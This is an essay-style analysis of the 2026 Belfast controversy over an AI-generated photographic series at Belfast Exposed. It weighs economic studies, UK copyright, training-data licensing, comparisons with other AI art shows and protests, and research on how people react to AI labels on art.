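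Earnings surveys measure artists' total income, so they cannot by themselves isolate the effect of AI. One example is the survey that DACS, a society that collects royalties for visual artists, commissioned from the University of Glasgow. Usable image generators arrived only in 2022, so any fall in income that began earlier must have started for other reasons. A Belfast photographer whose income has dropped sharply could therefore be wrong to see AI as the main reason.

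Economists have found better evidence of cause and effect in records from online marketplaces, which don't depend on people's memories or guesses. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) analysed job posts on a large freelancing site. After the main image generators came out, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell relative to posts for work the software could not easily do. This comparison accounts for changes that affected the whole site, such as the end of the pandemic boom in online hiring.

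Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on the platform Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). After DALL·E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, freelancers who offered design and image services lost jobs and earnings compared with those in fields less exposed to AI. Highly rated freelancers were also affected, so good work seems to have given little protection.

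Both studies cover the early generators, which were much worse than those of 2026. Freelance sites also specialise in small, quick jobs from distant clients, where a cheap substitute would probably do the most damage. A photographer with regular clients may have been safer. Neither study counted British photography commissions, and measuring how those changed would give better evidence than another members' survey.

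In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Goldberg and Lam studied an online stock photography marketplace that began to accept AI-generated images. The number of images for sale rose steeply, buyers benefited from the wider choice, and sellers of images made without AI were crowded out. This is the pattern the objectors fear, though buyers of stock pictures mostly want an adequate illustration and do not much care who made it.

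The claim about competition is therefore well supported for routine commercial pictures, including stock, simple design work and some advertising and illustration. It is weaker for weddings, news and portraits of real people, where the client needs a record of something that happened. There is hardly any evidence on exhibition photography. *Galatea* probably did not cost a photographer a fee, since Sheridan would otherwise have taken the pictures himself. If anyone lost money, it was the two actors he did not hire, though students' friends often do this work unpaid.

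### Does showing the work endorse the scraping?

Exhibiting *Galatea* was almost certainly legal. UK copyright does not include a right to stop people exhibiting a picture in public. A gallery can be liable if, in the course of business, it exhibits something it has reason to believe is an infringing copy. One of Sheridan's images would be an infringing copy only if it reproduced a substantial part of somebody's work, and nobody is reported to have recognised their own photograph in the series.

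The show also did no measurable harm to the people whose pictures were in the training data. The developer had copied those pictures before Sheridan typed his first prompt, and the generator did not use them again when it produced his images. No photographer would have been paid if Belfast Exposed had refused the work.

But a person can be wronged without being made worse off. Displaying looted objects in a museum does not take them a second time, but critics object because it treats ownership as settled while the people who lost the objects are still asking for them back. The argument from endorsement is similar. A respected photography gallery hung images made by an unlicensed process while photographers were contesting that process in court, and so treated their complaint as if it had already failed.

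The comparison is flawed because a looted bronze is the stolen object its owners want back, while *Galatea* contains no identifiable photograph. If the gallery had taken it down, there would have been nothing to return. The generator is a better match for the bronze. On that view, the developer holds the disputed property, Sheridan borrowed it, and the gallery showed what he made with it. Responsibility weakens along such a chain, though it does not vanish. Ordinary life would be impossible if it did not weaken, since few of the objectors, for example, could say where the minerals in their cameras came from.

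Defenders of the gallery can also argue that a critical, non-commercial showing differs from commercial use. An advertiser who generates a picture instead of commissioning one deprives a photographer of a fee and keeps the money, while a public gallery showing a satire about AI does neither. UK law makes similar allowances, including for non-commercial research and for quotation, criticism and parody.

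This is a good answer to the complaint about income but a weaker one to the complaint about consent, because those legal allowances excuse the person who does the copying. The training pictures were copied by a developer, very probably for profit, and not by Sheridan. That one of the developer's users later made something thoughtful does not change the terms on which it took the pictures.

The critical purpose of *Galatea* is also a weaker defence than it might be, because the work criticises other things. Its published captions deal with misogyny, patriarchal fantasy and the biases of image generators. They do not mention the people whose pictures were used to train the software, or the photographers' grievance.

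That omission deserves criticism more than the decision to hang the pictures does, and it was easy to fix. Belfast Exposed could have asked Sheridan which generator he used, told visitors what its developer had disclosed about the training data, and said that photographers were disputing its use. It would then be hard to accuse the gallery of treating the matter as settled. People who want no such work on the walls would still object, but they would need an argument other than that exhibiting it is an endorsement.

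### What licensed or self-made training data would fix

Some developers do train on licensed pictures. In 2023, Getty launched a generator trained on its library of licensed stock images. If Sheridan had used a similar generator, the complaint about unlicensed copying would have largely disappeared.

Even a licence from an agency would not always have meant that the photographer consented. According to the High Court judgment, Getty buys some collections outright and pays some photographers a day rate under contracts that give it the copyright or a permanent exclusive licence. A photographer who signed such a contract in 2010 could not have had image generators in mind. When Getty announced an agreement in June 2026 for OpenAI to display its pictures, *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) raised the same concern about whether artists would be treated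 fairly.

The payments might also be tiny. If a developer paid $100 million for two billion pictures, each would earn five cents. Thomas Barwick, a photographer whose company joined Getty's case, has about 35,000 still pictures on its websites. At that rate, they would earn a one-time payment of $1,750, and most photographers have far fewer pictures.

A client can still replace a photographer with a generator trained on licensed images, and the lost commission could easily exceed a lifetime of licence fees. Licensing would help indirectly if paying for data made generators more expensive. But for someone whose main worry is income, the source of the training data hardly matters.

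An artist can go further and train only on pictures they made themselves, but this is hard because a generator that can respond to any prompt needs many millions of captioned pictures. Artists who speak of training on their own work have often adjusted an existing generator with a few dozen or a few thousand of their pictures. The result imitates their style but still relies on everything the original developer scraped. Even a collection as large as the one Refik Anadol's studio compiled raises the question of who took the pictures in it.

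Belfast Exposed has over a million negatives and slides, and could in principle let an artist train a small, specialised generator on them. It would need permission from the copyright owners, since holding negatives in trust for the community does not give the gallery the right to copy them, and contributors from the 1980s might well object.

Cleaner data would have worked against the artistic aim of *Galatea*. Sheridan wanted to expose the biases that image generators absorb, which come largely from the uncurated web. A generator trained on licensed stock photos would also have shown biases, but they would have been those of an industry that selects and sells its pictures.

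## August to December 2026: why some AI exhibitions drew protest and others did not

Tom May's Creative Bloq article of 3 August compared *Galatea* with four other recent uses of AI in art that, as far as May knew, had drawn far less backlash. Two were by Refik Anadol, who turns large datasets into room-sized moving projections. Anadol showed *Living Architecture: Gehry* at the Guggenheim Bilbao in 2025 and *Machine Dreams: Rainforest* at Dataland, a new museum of AI art in Los Angeles. The third was *processing… Art and Advanced Technologies*, an archive show at Serpentine South in London. The fourth was *Taken AI* by Haus of Thrills, a browser-based piece that lets anyone overwrite a Van Gogh with AI prompts.

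May gives a different reason why each of the other exhibitions avoided protest. Anadol's studio compiled its own training data, about 35 million architectural images, instead of using artwork scraped from the internet. The Serpentine presented AI as a subject of study. *Taken AI* was never presented as a finished piece. Sheridan had none of these "get-outs", as May calls them, because he used a general-purpose generator and exhibited the results as finished work. He also showed them in a photography gallery, in front of the people angriest about scraping.

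The table lists these cases alongside the National Portrait Gallery's commission from Es Devlin, which May's comparison leaves out, and two protests outside Northern Ireland.

| Work | Training data | How presented | Venue | Artist's standing | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Living Architecture: Gehry* (2025) | 35 million architectural images compiled by the studio | Finished installation | Art museum | Internationally known | No comparable row |
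| *Machine Dreams: Rainforest* (2026) | Millions of images and sounds of nature | Finished installation | Museum of AI art | Internationally known, and co-founder of the museum | Mostly favourable at first |
| *processing…* | Not central, as the show is an archive | AI as a subject of study | Public art gallery | Not about one artist | No comparable row |
| *Taken AI* | Not stated | Unfinished, open to the public, satirical | Web browser | Much less known than Anadol | No comparable row |
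| Devlin's commission (2026) | Not stated | Commissioned portraits | National museum | Leading stage designer | Debate in the design press |
| *Galatea* (2026) | Very probably scraped | Finished satirical series | Photography gallery | New graduate | Calls for removal, an apology and a boycott |
| Christie's *Augmented Intelligence* (2025) | Mixed | Works for sale | Auction house | Mostly established | Letter with over 6,000 signatures |
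| Beeple's *Diffuse Control* (2026 showing) | Not stated, with pictures from the museum's collection as input | Constantly changing, made with visitors | Art museum | World-famous | Probably the show that several hundred people opposed |

### How much four quiet shows can prove

If one AI exhibition in ten drew a serious protest, purely by chance, the probability that four exhibitions would all avoid one would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If the rate were one in four, it would still be 32 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate, but May's four quiet shows are roughly what one would expect even if training data and presentation made no difference.

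A show can also avoid protest because few people noticed it. *Taken AI* has no physical gallery, no grant and no regular exhibitors who could threaten to stay away. May does not say which generator it uses, and if that generator was also trained on scraped pictures, the objection to *Galatea* would apply in full. Van Gogh died in 1890 and his paintings are out of copyright, but that covers only the picture that visitors overwrite.

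The second exemption is less clear-cut than it looks, because *Galatea* is also about AI. The Serpentine show is an archive show about the field, whereas Sheridan used a generator to make the exhibits. That difference would matter to an objector who cares about how pictures are made, but it also means the Serpentine show hardly tests whether people will accept AI-generated images in a gallery.

Anadol's shows are a better test because they consist of AI output and draw large audiences. According to Michigan Public (2026), Dataland's first exhibition draws on millions of images and sounds of nature, and it opened at a time of pushback against AI art. The museum promises an ethical approach to AI and data. Lunt (2026), in *AI artwork*, describes the early public response as largely positive, though the people Lunt mentions are influencers whom the museum had invited to a soft opening. They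 liked a headset that released scents to match the pictures. Lunt was less enthusiastic, and compared the display of visitors' biometric data on the walls of one room to the way Spotify makes data collection look exciting.

Anadol has also drawn criticism despite sourcing data carefully. In December a new version of a work Anadol made with the Yawanawa, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, opened at the Art Basel fair in Miami Beach. The community's leaders were partners in the project, which is close to the opposite of scraping. Di Liscia (2026), in *Why Did an Amazonian Indigenous Group Partner With Refik Anadol*, still asked them and Anadol why they were working with a technology that many people say threatens Indigenous lands and the environment, a complaint that permission from the people whose material is used does not answer.

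May's first exception, for artists who train a system on their own data, is also very expensive to meet. Google Cloud and the chip maker NVIDIA funded Dataland, and an artist with backers like these can afford to assemble millions of pictures and train a system on them, which a student finishing an MFA in Belfast cannot. If galleries took May's explanation as a rule, they would mostly admit AI art by people with studios and sponsors, and turn away satirists who use a subscription tool to make work about robots. Where training data comes from still matters, but whether artists use their own is a poor test of their good faith.

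Of the exhibitions that drew little protest, the National Portrait Gallery's is the hardest for May to explain. In June, he had reported on Devlin's commission under a headline about how artists should respond to it, so he evidently thought they might object. Portrait painters and photographers have as much at stake in what that gallery shows as Belfast photographers have in what their galleries show, and it runs a well-known photographic portrait prize. Yet no boycott like the one in Belfast seems to have followed. Devlin's fame, how she made the portraits, and luck could each account for this.

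A national museum's prestige does not by itself prevent protest. On 27 January the British Museum posted AI-generated pictures of a woman looking at its exhibits on Instagram and Facebook. Schonauer (2026), in *British Museum Faces Backlash After Using AI-Generated Images*, reports that several archaeologists criticised the posts and that the online reaction was quick. The pictures were publicity, not art, so the museum could not defend them as an artist's expression. It also used a generator for work that a photographer and a model would normally do, and the evidence of lost income is strongest for this kind of substitution.

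### The letter against Christie's

In February 2025 the auction house Christie's was preparing *Augmented Intelligence*, a sale entirely of works made with machine learning. Tech.co's *Artists Urge Christie’s to Cancel AI Art Auction After Theft Claims* reported 20 lots, priced at up to $250,000. Artists asked Christie's to cancel the sale in an open letter, which had 4,000 signatures when Hypebeast's *Christie's First AI Art Auction Sparks Backlash* appeared and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, eventually had more than 6,000.

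The signatories' main complaint was the one photographers made in Belfast. Pontone reported for the art magazine Hyperallergic that they objected to works made with models trained on copyrighted work without a licence. They accused AI companies of "mass theft of human artists' work" and told Christie's that its support rewarded those companies. Two of the signatories, Karla Ortiz and Kelly McKernan, were already suing image generator companies. Ortiz told Michigan Public (2025) that Christie's "just doesn't care about artists".

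Christie's gave a defence very similar to May's first, telling the Guardian that "in most cases" the artists had trained the AI on their own inputs. If that was true, and using their own data protects artists' work from protest, the letter should have targeted only a few lots. The signatories referred to "many" of the works rather than all of them, but they asked Christie's to cancel the whole sale. That included Anadol's *ISS Dreams*, whose training data was 1.2 million pictures taken from the International Space Station. Anadol pointed out that these came from public NASA collections that artists had used for decades. The sale also included Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, who had helped set up a website where artists can check whether their pictures are in the LAION list.

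However, "own inputs" is vague and could cover artists who had only adjusted an existing generator built on scraped data. Christie's said "in most cases", so by its own account some lots had no such defence. The signatories had no practical way to tell which lots those were, so one would expect them to make a blanket demand. May's explanation fits this case better if it is about what objectors can see and believe rather than what the training data contained.

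The artists' reputations made little difference. Christie's stressed that they had established practices and that leading museums had collected work by some of them, but thousands of people still signed the open letter against the sale. Christie's held the sale, which brought in about $729,000.

Earlier sales of AI art had been much calmer. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait by the French group Obvious for more than $400,000, and in 2024 a painting by Ai-Da, a robot, sold for over $1 million at Sotheby's. Neither sale seems to have provoked a letter on this scale. Obvious had used historical portraits as training data, which fits May's explanation. Working artists also had much less to fear in 2018, when nobody could type a sentence and get a finished illustration. That had changed by the time of the Ai-Da sale, but people could treat a single painting as a curiosity. An auction house that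 devotes a whole sale to AI makes a broader statement about what it considers art.

### Hundreds against Beeple

Beeple is a digital artist from Wisconsin whose collage *Everydays* sold at Christie's for $69 million in 2021. In October 2026 several hundred people protested against an AI project by Beeple, according to *Több százan tiltakoznak egy AI-művészeti kiállítás ellen, a múzeum mégsem hátrál meg* (2026) in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet. The report says the dispute was about copyright and ethics and that the museum refused to back down.

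The museum was probably the Madison Museum of Contemporary Art (MMoCA) in Wisconsin, which was showing Beeple's *Diffuse Control* at the time. The installation has twelve very large screens, on which AI and visitors turn pictures from the museum's permanent collection into new ones. MMoCA's *Diffuse Control by Beeple* gives the dates as 19 September 2026 to 10 January 2027 and describes the work as "blurring the boundaries between artist, technology, and viewer". Artists with work in the collection might well have objected to that blurring.

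If Madison was the place, the case is unusually informative because two other institutions had already shown the same work. It premiered at The Shed in New York, where it ran from June to September 2025 with source pictures chosen by curators, according to The Shed's *Diffuse Control by Beeple*. The Los Angeles County Museum of Art (LACMA) then showed it from October 2025 to January 2026 with public-domain pictures, according to LACMA's *Diffuse Control by Beeple*. Neither showing seems to have drawn a similar protest. The artist was equally famous in all three cities, so fame cannot explain the difference.

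The choice of pictures might explain the protest. A museum of contemporary art collects work by many artists who are alive or recently dead, and most of that work is still in copyright. An artist who sold or gave a picture to the museum in 1995 expected visitors to look at it, but probably not to feed it through a generator. If this explanation is right, the protest supports the idea behind May's first get-out, that permission matters. The complaint is also more concrete than in Belfast, where nobody could point to a particular picture behind *Galatea*.

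The same protest counts against the third explanation, that unfinished works avoid protest. *Diffuse Control* never becomes a finished picture, and visitors help to make it, much as they do with *Taken AI*, but it still drew protest.

Training an AI model on a museum's collection is not sufficient to start a protest, though it may be enough when artists are already angry. In 2022 New York's Museum of Modern Art showed Anadol's *Unsupervised*, which was trained on the museum's own collection, including much modern and contemporary art. The critic Jerry Saltz called it a glorified lava lamp, but artists did not organise against it, and the museum later acquired the work. *Unsupervised* produced drifting abstract shapes and opened just as image generators were reaching the public. By the autumn of 2026 people had had four years to form a view of these tools.

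Beeple's other 2026 show drew a different type of criticism. The Neue Nationalgalerie in Berlin exhibited *Regular Animals*, an installation of robotic dogs, from 29 April to 10 May. Many of the robots had earlier sold for $100,000 each. Scientific American quotes Di Liscia as saying the work's purpose was "to advance crypto wealth" by drawing the viewer into the ploy. Di Liscia disliked the work and its economics but did not ask the museum to take it down.

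### Medium, local mood and standing

Belfast Exposed's focus on photography probably made the dispute there more likely and more bitter, but it cannot fully explain why some exhibitions drew protest, since neither Christie's nor MMoCA specialises in the medium. Photographers have reason to object more to convincing imitations of photographs than to Anadol's projections of swirling data, which nobody would mistake for documentary prints.

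A dispute at a New York photography fair in April 2026 suggests that AI work can draw objections even when it starts from a real photograph and may infringe no copyright. The Danziger gallery offered AI-colourised editions of *Moonrise, Hernandez, New Mexico*, a black-and-white photograph that Ansel Adams took in 1941. The trust that manages Adams's publishing rights said that the dealer had not told it about the editions and had exploited Adams's name and reputation. The dealer replied that the photograph was in the public domain and that he "had every right" to make a new work from it, according to Hyperallergic's *Ansel Adams Trust Decries Dealer's Sale of Photo Colorized Using AI*. The trust's objections were more about respect and permission than about whether the result was a photograph.

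Smaller venues have also had disputes over altered photographs. Poli (2026) reported in *Filter or faux paus* that the artist Christine Texiera withdrew her paintings and notecards from Fiddleheads Gallery in Massachusetts in August because she disagreed with its policy on altered photographs. A written policy can cause disputes even though it lets artists know what to expect.

AI-generated work was already contentious in Belfast. The Vault market's ban was seven months old when the row broke out, and music caused arguments too. The BBC's *Is it OK to play AI songs on the radio?* describes AI-generated songs with a Northern Irish theme that people played hundreds of thousands of times on social media. The songs divided opinion once local commercial stations broadcast them, and the stations later dropped them from their playlists.

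But local mood cannot easily explain the response to Khaled Barakeh's AI pictures based on asylum seekers' testimonies. They were shown at the MAC, a general arts centre in the same city, and were closer to documentary than *Galatea*, yet no boycott of the MAC is known to have followed. This supports the medium as an explanation, but it is only one comparison, and visitors could sympathise with Barakeh's reason for using AI. The mood in Belfast does not explain why people signed the Christie's letter either.

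Of the three, the artist's standing explains the least. Beeple and Anadol are among the world's best-known digital artists, and protesters targeted both, Anadol as one of the artists in a larger sale. A graduate may be an easier target for insults, and fame can bring an artist a friendlier first audience, but fame does not seem to prevent organised opposition.

The recurring complaint in Belfast, at Christie's and in the Beeple dispute is about permission. This supports May's emphasis on training data, although protesters react to what they believe about the data. The medium helps explain why a small graduate show became a target when much larger AI exhibitions did not. Protest also depends on somebody feeling entitled to complain to the institution. Belfast photographers need Belfast Exposed, and artists sell through Christie's, but hardly any working photographers hoped to show at Dataland,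 which was built for AI art. The National Portrait Gallery is an exception, and with one exception in eight cases, the pattern is only suggestive.

### What an AI label does to a picture

A simpler theory is that people just dislike AI art. In experiments, many people do, even when nothing in the picture explains their dislike.

In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed participants AI-generated paintings and randomly labelled each one human-created or AI-created. Participants rated the paintings labelled human-created higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, any consistent difference in ratings must have come from the labels rather than the paintings. In a second study, the researchers asked about the story behind each picture and the effort it seemed to have taken, and both affected how much the label changed ratings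 of liking and beauty.

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, found the same penalty across six experiments with 2,965 people. It persisted when participants said they could not tell the AI work from human work, and when they believed a person had collaborated with the AI. The last result suggests that viewers may accept Sheridan's defence that *Galatea* took far more than pressing a button and still rate the pictures lower.

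Without labels, people may instead prefer AI-generated art. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), van Hees, Grootswagers, Quek and Varlet showed people pairs of artworks, one by a human and one by the image generator DALL·E 2. Participants asked which they preferred tended to choose the AI-generated picture, even though a separate group did better than chance at telling which was which.

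All three studies measured opinions of single pictures on a screen, mostly made with old generators. None tested satirical work, showed the pictures in a gallery or included a caption explaining why the artist used AI. The studies make it plausible that some visitors would have liked *Galatea* better if they had thought a photographer staged it, but nobody has tested this with Sheridan's pictures.

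A general dislike of AI images also cannot explain why some shows drew protest and others did not. If an AI label took one point off every picture's score out of ten, Anadol's projections and Sheridan's scenes would both lose a point, and the gap between them would stay the same. Something else must differ between the shows, such as the audience, the venue or what people think went into the software.

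Differences in audience are a plausible explanation. Bellaiche and colleagues found that participants with a more favourable attitude to AI penalised the AI label differently when they judged profundity and worth. Most visitors to a museum of AI art have chosen to see AI art, whereas the followers of a photography gallery have chosen photographs. The same dislike in the general population could therefore lead to a pleasant opening in Los Angeles and a boycott call in Belfast. Rating a picture lower is also much milder than demanding its removal, and most people who dislike an exhibition just don't go.

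Some objections to AI art apply however good the image looks and whatever data the model was trained on. In October Pope Leo XIV wrote on social media of an "ontological difference", meaning a difference in what the two things are, between art and what a machine generates by calculation from other people's images. In *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*, the artist and curator Yavuz (2026) replied that AI is the latest in a long line of artists' tools. Yavuz wrote that artists often use AI systems to expose the systems' biases and limits, which is also Sheridan's defence, but that an AI work should not need such a purpose to deserve recognition.

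Yavuz's best examples come from photography. Richard Mosse made portraits of fighters in eastern Congo on infrared film, which the US military had developed to detect camouflage and which turned the surrounding greenery bright pink. Jon Rafman made a body of work entirely from screenshots of Google Street View, whose cameras nobody had pointed with any artistic purpose. These examples are good answers to the claim that a tool with a bad history, or a picture taken by a machine, cannot lead to art. They are less useful against the Belfast objectors, because light from a real scene reached both Mosse's film and Google's cameras. A photography gallery could therefore hang both artists and still refuse *Galatea*.

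### Posters, songs and no new rules

In Northern Ireland the argument spread to pubs, and some bars declared themselves free of AI-made posters. Belfast had many events to advertise that summer. Belfast City Council (2026) had announced a programme for Fleadh Cheoil na hÉireann, the big annual festival of Irish traditional music, which the city hosted from 2 to 9 August with a fringe of more than 90 events.

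Publicans elsewhere have taken the same stand. The Thomas House, a punk rock pub in Dublin, banned AI-generated gig posters after staff noticed six-fingered people on them. According to Fagan, the pub accepted that bands can be broke but did not think an "earth-killing app" was the answer. Fagan adds that the pub is on the same street as a leading art college, where plenty of students could design a gig poster in an afternoon. Global News reported that Gus' Pub in Halifax, Canada, stopped taking AI-generated flyers because its community is largely made up of artists. The bars' stance therefore partly reflects a wider feeling among people who run music venues, and it would be a mistake to treat it as fallout from *Galatea*.

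A poster is in some ways a better target than Sheridan's series. A band that generates one has usually avoided paying a designer or asking a friend, so the complaint about lost work applies directly. The bar loses almost nothing by refusing it, and the band can bring another. Enforcement will get harder, though. Six-fingered hands were a fault of early generators, and a bar that relies on spotting mistakes will mostly catch people who use old software or don't check their posters.

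*The Old Town Project Vol. 1*, the musicians' release that McFee reported on 11 November, is a different form of protest from a boycott. It gives listeners an alternative made by people, and no venue has to take anything down.

By early December, neither Belfast Exposed nor Ulster University appeared to have published a policy on AI-generated work in response to the dispute, and the Arts Council of Northern Ireland did not appear to have set new conditions for the galleries it funds. Students preparing for the next graduate show would have to ask their tutors whether they could exhibit a series like *Galatea*.
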